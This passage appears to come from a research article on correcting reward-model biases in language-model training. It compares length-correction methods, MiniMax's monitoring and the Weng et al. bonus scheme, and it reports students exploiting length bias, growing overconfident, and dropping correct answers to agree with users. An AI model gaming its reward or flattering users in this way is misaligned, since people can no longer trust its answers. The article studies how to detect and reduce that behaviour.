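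A second theorem shows that it is enough to train one student on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, from the same starting model, and measure how much they differ in true reward and in every other unwanted trait. Selecting the best of several answers can approximate this training with less compute. The theorem follows almost directly from how Lamparth and colleagues define the four results, and the measurement is still difficult in practice because a conversation has no agreed measure of true reward.

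### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for this evidence in 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reports enough to show that a correction removed one bias without moving it to another trait.

| Evidence about the trained or selected answers | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but the other traits are not fully reported | 12 |
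| The effect of the correction was not measured or not isolated | 13 |

This standard is strict, and many of the methods may work well without meeting it. But none of the studies measured the trained student's confidence, the trait that shifted in the GRPO experiment.

In one of the five failures, Singhal and colleagues changed the data, balancing their training pairs by length so that the reward model could not rely on it. On WebGPT, this cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than chance. Balancing the data removes length as a shortcut, but the reward model can learn quality only if the remaining differences between the answers carry enough information about it.

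Two of the five are listed because of new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. They used each of five reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to a prompt, with and without a length correction. One correction, from Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a curve relating score to length across the whole dataset and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the only answers that selection compares, that average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and the correlation was now negative for four of the five reward models. On conversational prompts, the corrected choices were worse than the originals for two reward models and better for two. On grade-school mathematics, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

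Differences between prompts could explain the discrepancy. If prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores, part of the overall correlation between length and score does not reflect a preference for longer answers to the same question. Subtracting the whole correlation then penalises length too heavily within each prompt.

The other method was the internal length correction from *One Bias After Another*. It improved the chosen conversational answers for four reward models and made them worse for the fifth. Three of the five researchers had helped write that earlier paper, but because of this result they still counted their own method among the five.

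### Subtracting, separating and monitoring

The simplest repair is to subtract a penalty for the trait from the score, which leaves the reward model unchanged. The penalty can also target agreement, as in the one Shapira and colleagues derived. Choosing how much to subtract is difficult. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *ODIN* that the relation between reward and length can keep changing as the student's answers change. A fixed penalty may therefore be too weak at one stage of training and too strong at another.

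One group of researchers tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model. Their model has two output layers that share the rest of the network. Each layer produces a score, and the sum of the two scores has to predict which answer people preferred. Extra loss terms push one score to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. After training, they discard the length score and train the student with only the other one.

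This correction nearly eliminated the correlation with length on conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent, but the breakdown of that accuracy is less reassuring.

| Reward model | Right when people chose the longer answer | Right when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Separated quality score | 82.4% | 45.4% |

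People chose the longer answer in 66 per cent of the test pairs. Calculating from these figures, the ordinary reward model favoured the longer answer in about 78 per cent of pairs and the separated score in about 73 per cent, still more often than people did. Training had removed the correlation between the separated score and length across answers to many different prompts, but that does not guarantee that length has no effect when the score compares two answers to the same prompt.

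The students nevertheless improved. When GPT-4 compared each student's answers with the starting model's, students trained on the separated score did better than students trained on the ordinary reward model whose answers had the same average length. In a small study, eight college raters also preferred answers from students trained on the separated score to those from students trained with a length penalty. Chen and colleagues did not measure confidence or sycophancy.

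Later attempts to reproduce the benefit had mixed results. According to Lamparth and colleagues, one team found that a student trained with the method won 28 per cent of comparisons with an ordinary student and lost 31 per cent, but the team did not match the answers for length. Another team found a clear loss on AlpacaEval, but its student also finished below its starting level, so the training itself may have failed.

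Both approaches set the correction before training starts to change the student. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, tried corrections of this kind when it trained its reasoning model MiniMax-M1. For tasks without a single correct answer, a generative reward model (a language model that writes out its judgement) compared each response with a reference answer. It favoured longer responses whether or not they reasoned better. MiniMax varied the lengths and sources of the reward model's training data, added examples designed to expose its weaknesses and changed its architecture. These checks and repairs before reinforcement learning still often failed to stop the student from exploiting the length bias during it.

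MiniMax therefore monitored the student throughout training and recalibrated the reward model immediately when the student's answers grew longer without a gain in task success or depth of reasoning. It also limited the effect of extreme scores. A simple cap on length would not have suited this model, because the developers wanted it to reason at length on hard problems and later raised its output limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens.

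Monitoring directly addresses the gap in the theorem because it examines the answers that training produces. MiniMax's experience suggests that the gap matters in practice, but the company did not publish a comparison with an unmonitored run or say how often it had to recalibrate. A monitor also catches only what it measures, so one that tracks length would miss a student's growing confidence in its mistakes.

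### Keeping the direction and changing the size

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) has the best results so far for controlling length without losing measured quality. Its method changes how training uses the scores. GRPO and similar algorithms reinforce answers that score above their group's average. Correcting scores for length changes that average, so training can switch between reinforcing and discouraging an answer even if that answer's own score stays the same.

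Suppose three answers score 0.66, 0.62 and 0.52, for an average of 0.60, and are 500, 900 and 400 tokens long, respectively. Adding a bonus of 0.05 to each of the two shorter answers raises the average to about 0.63. The longest answer still scores 0.62, but training now discourages it because that score is below the average.

Weng and colleagues compare the answers on quality first. An answer receives a bonus only if it is above average in quality and shorter than the average length of that better group. Here, the 500-token answer receives a bonus, the long answer is still slightly encouraged, and the poor 400-token answer is still discouraged. The bonus is larger when the better answers have similar scores and smaller when one is clearly best.

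They compared this with the rescaled reward of Li and colleagues, which had kept answers short in earlier tests. IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The average score also covers difficult prompts and creative writing, which GPT-4.1 judged.

| Model and training | Average score | Average tokens | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 20.5 | 3,792 | 29.2 |
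| No length control | 32.0 | 4,207 | 26.9 |
| Rescaled reward | 29.2 | 2,824 | 25.1 |
| Bonus for good short answers | 32.3 | 2,845 | 26.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash before training | 43.0 | 6,571 | 53.0 |
| No length control | 60.3 | 7,199 | 40.1 |
| Rescaled reward | 55.1 | 4,780 | 36.6 |
| Bonus for good short answers | 60.0 | 4,904 | 39.0 |

The new method cut length by about a third and kept 98 to 102 per cent of the gain in average score, while the rescaled reward kept 70 to 76 per cent. Preserving the direction was not enough, because when Weng and colleagues used a bonus of constant strength, which also never reverses an answer's treatment, the Qwen student kept only 82 per cent of its gain.

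These results show that length can be controlled without lowering measured quality. The setup differed from the GRPO experiment in ways that may explain the better outcome. The answers were thousands of tokens long, including the model's private reasoning, so they probably contained more text that the student could drop without harm. The bonus also never rewarded brevity in answers of below-average quality.

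The method still preserves the direction set by the reward model, which in these runs was the same Skywork model that Lamparth and colleagues used. Training without any length control raised GLM's creative writing score from 47.5 to 80.6 but lowered its IFBench score by 13 points. The reward model had already moved GLM away from instruction following, which the trainers presumably wanted, and a length correction that preserves the reward model's preferences cannot undo that.

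### What would show that no other trait moved

Weng and colleagues report benchmark scores and length, but not stated confidence or sycophancy. If the shorter answers had also become more confident or more flattering, GPT-4.1 might have rated them just as highly. Their results therefore fit both a correction that changed only length and one that also shifted another trait without lowering the scores.

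To tell these apart, a researcher would train students with and without the correction, using several random seeds and at least two unrelated starting models. Questions with known answers would measure accuracy and whether stated confidence still matches it. Other tests would cover agreement with mistaken users, refusals and formatting. Any judge of general quality would have to be independent of the reward model, because otherwise it might have the same preference that the student learned to exploit.

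A finding of no significant change would not be enough to show that nothing changed. In the GRPO experiment, the students abandoned right answers 58 per cent of the time without the penalty and 60 per cent with the stronger penalty, each with a margin of about six points. The true difference could be anything from a fall of about six points to a rise of about ten. The researcher would need to decide beforehand how large a change matters, then collect enough data to rule out a change of that size.

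Even a precise result would cover only the traits on the list. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit which found that the Skywork reward model gave higher scores to answers with invented quotations from named officials and to answers with triple spaces between words. A researcher who tracked only length, confidence and agreement would have missed both.
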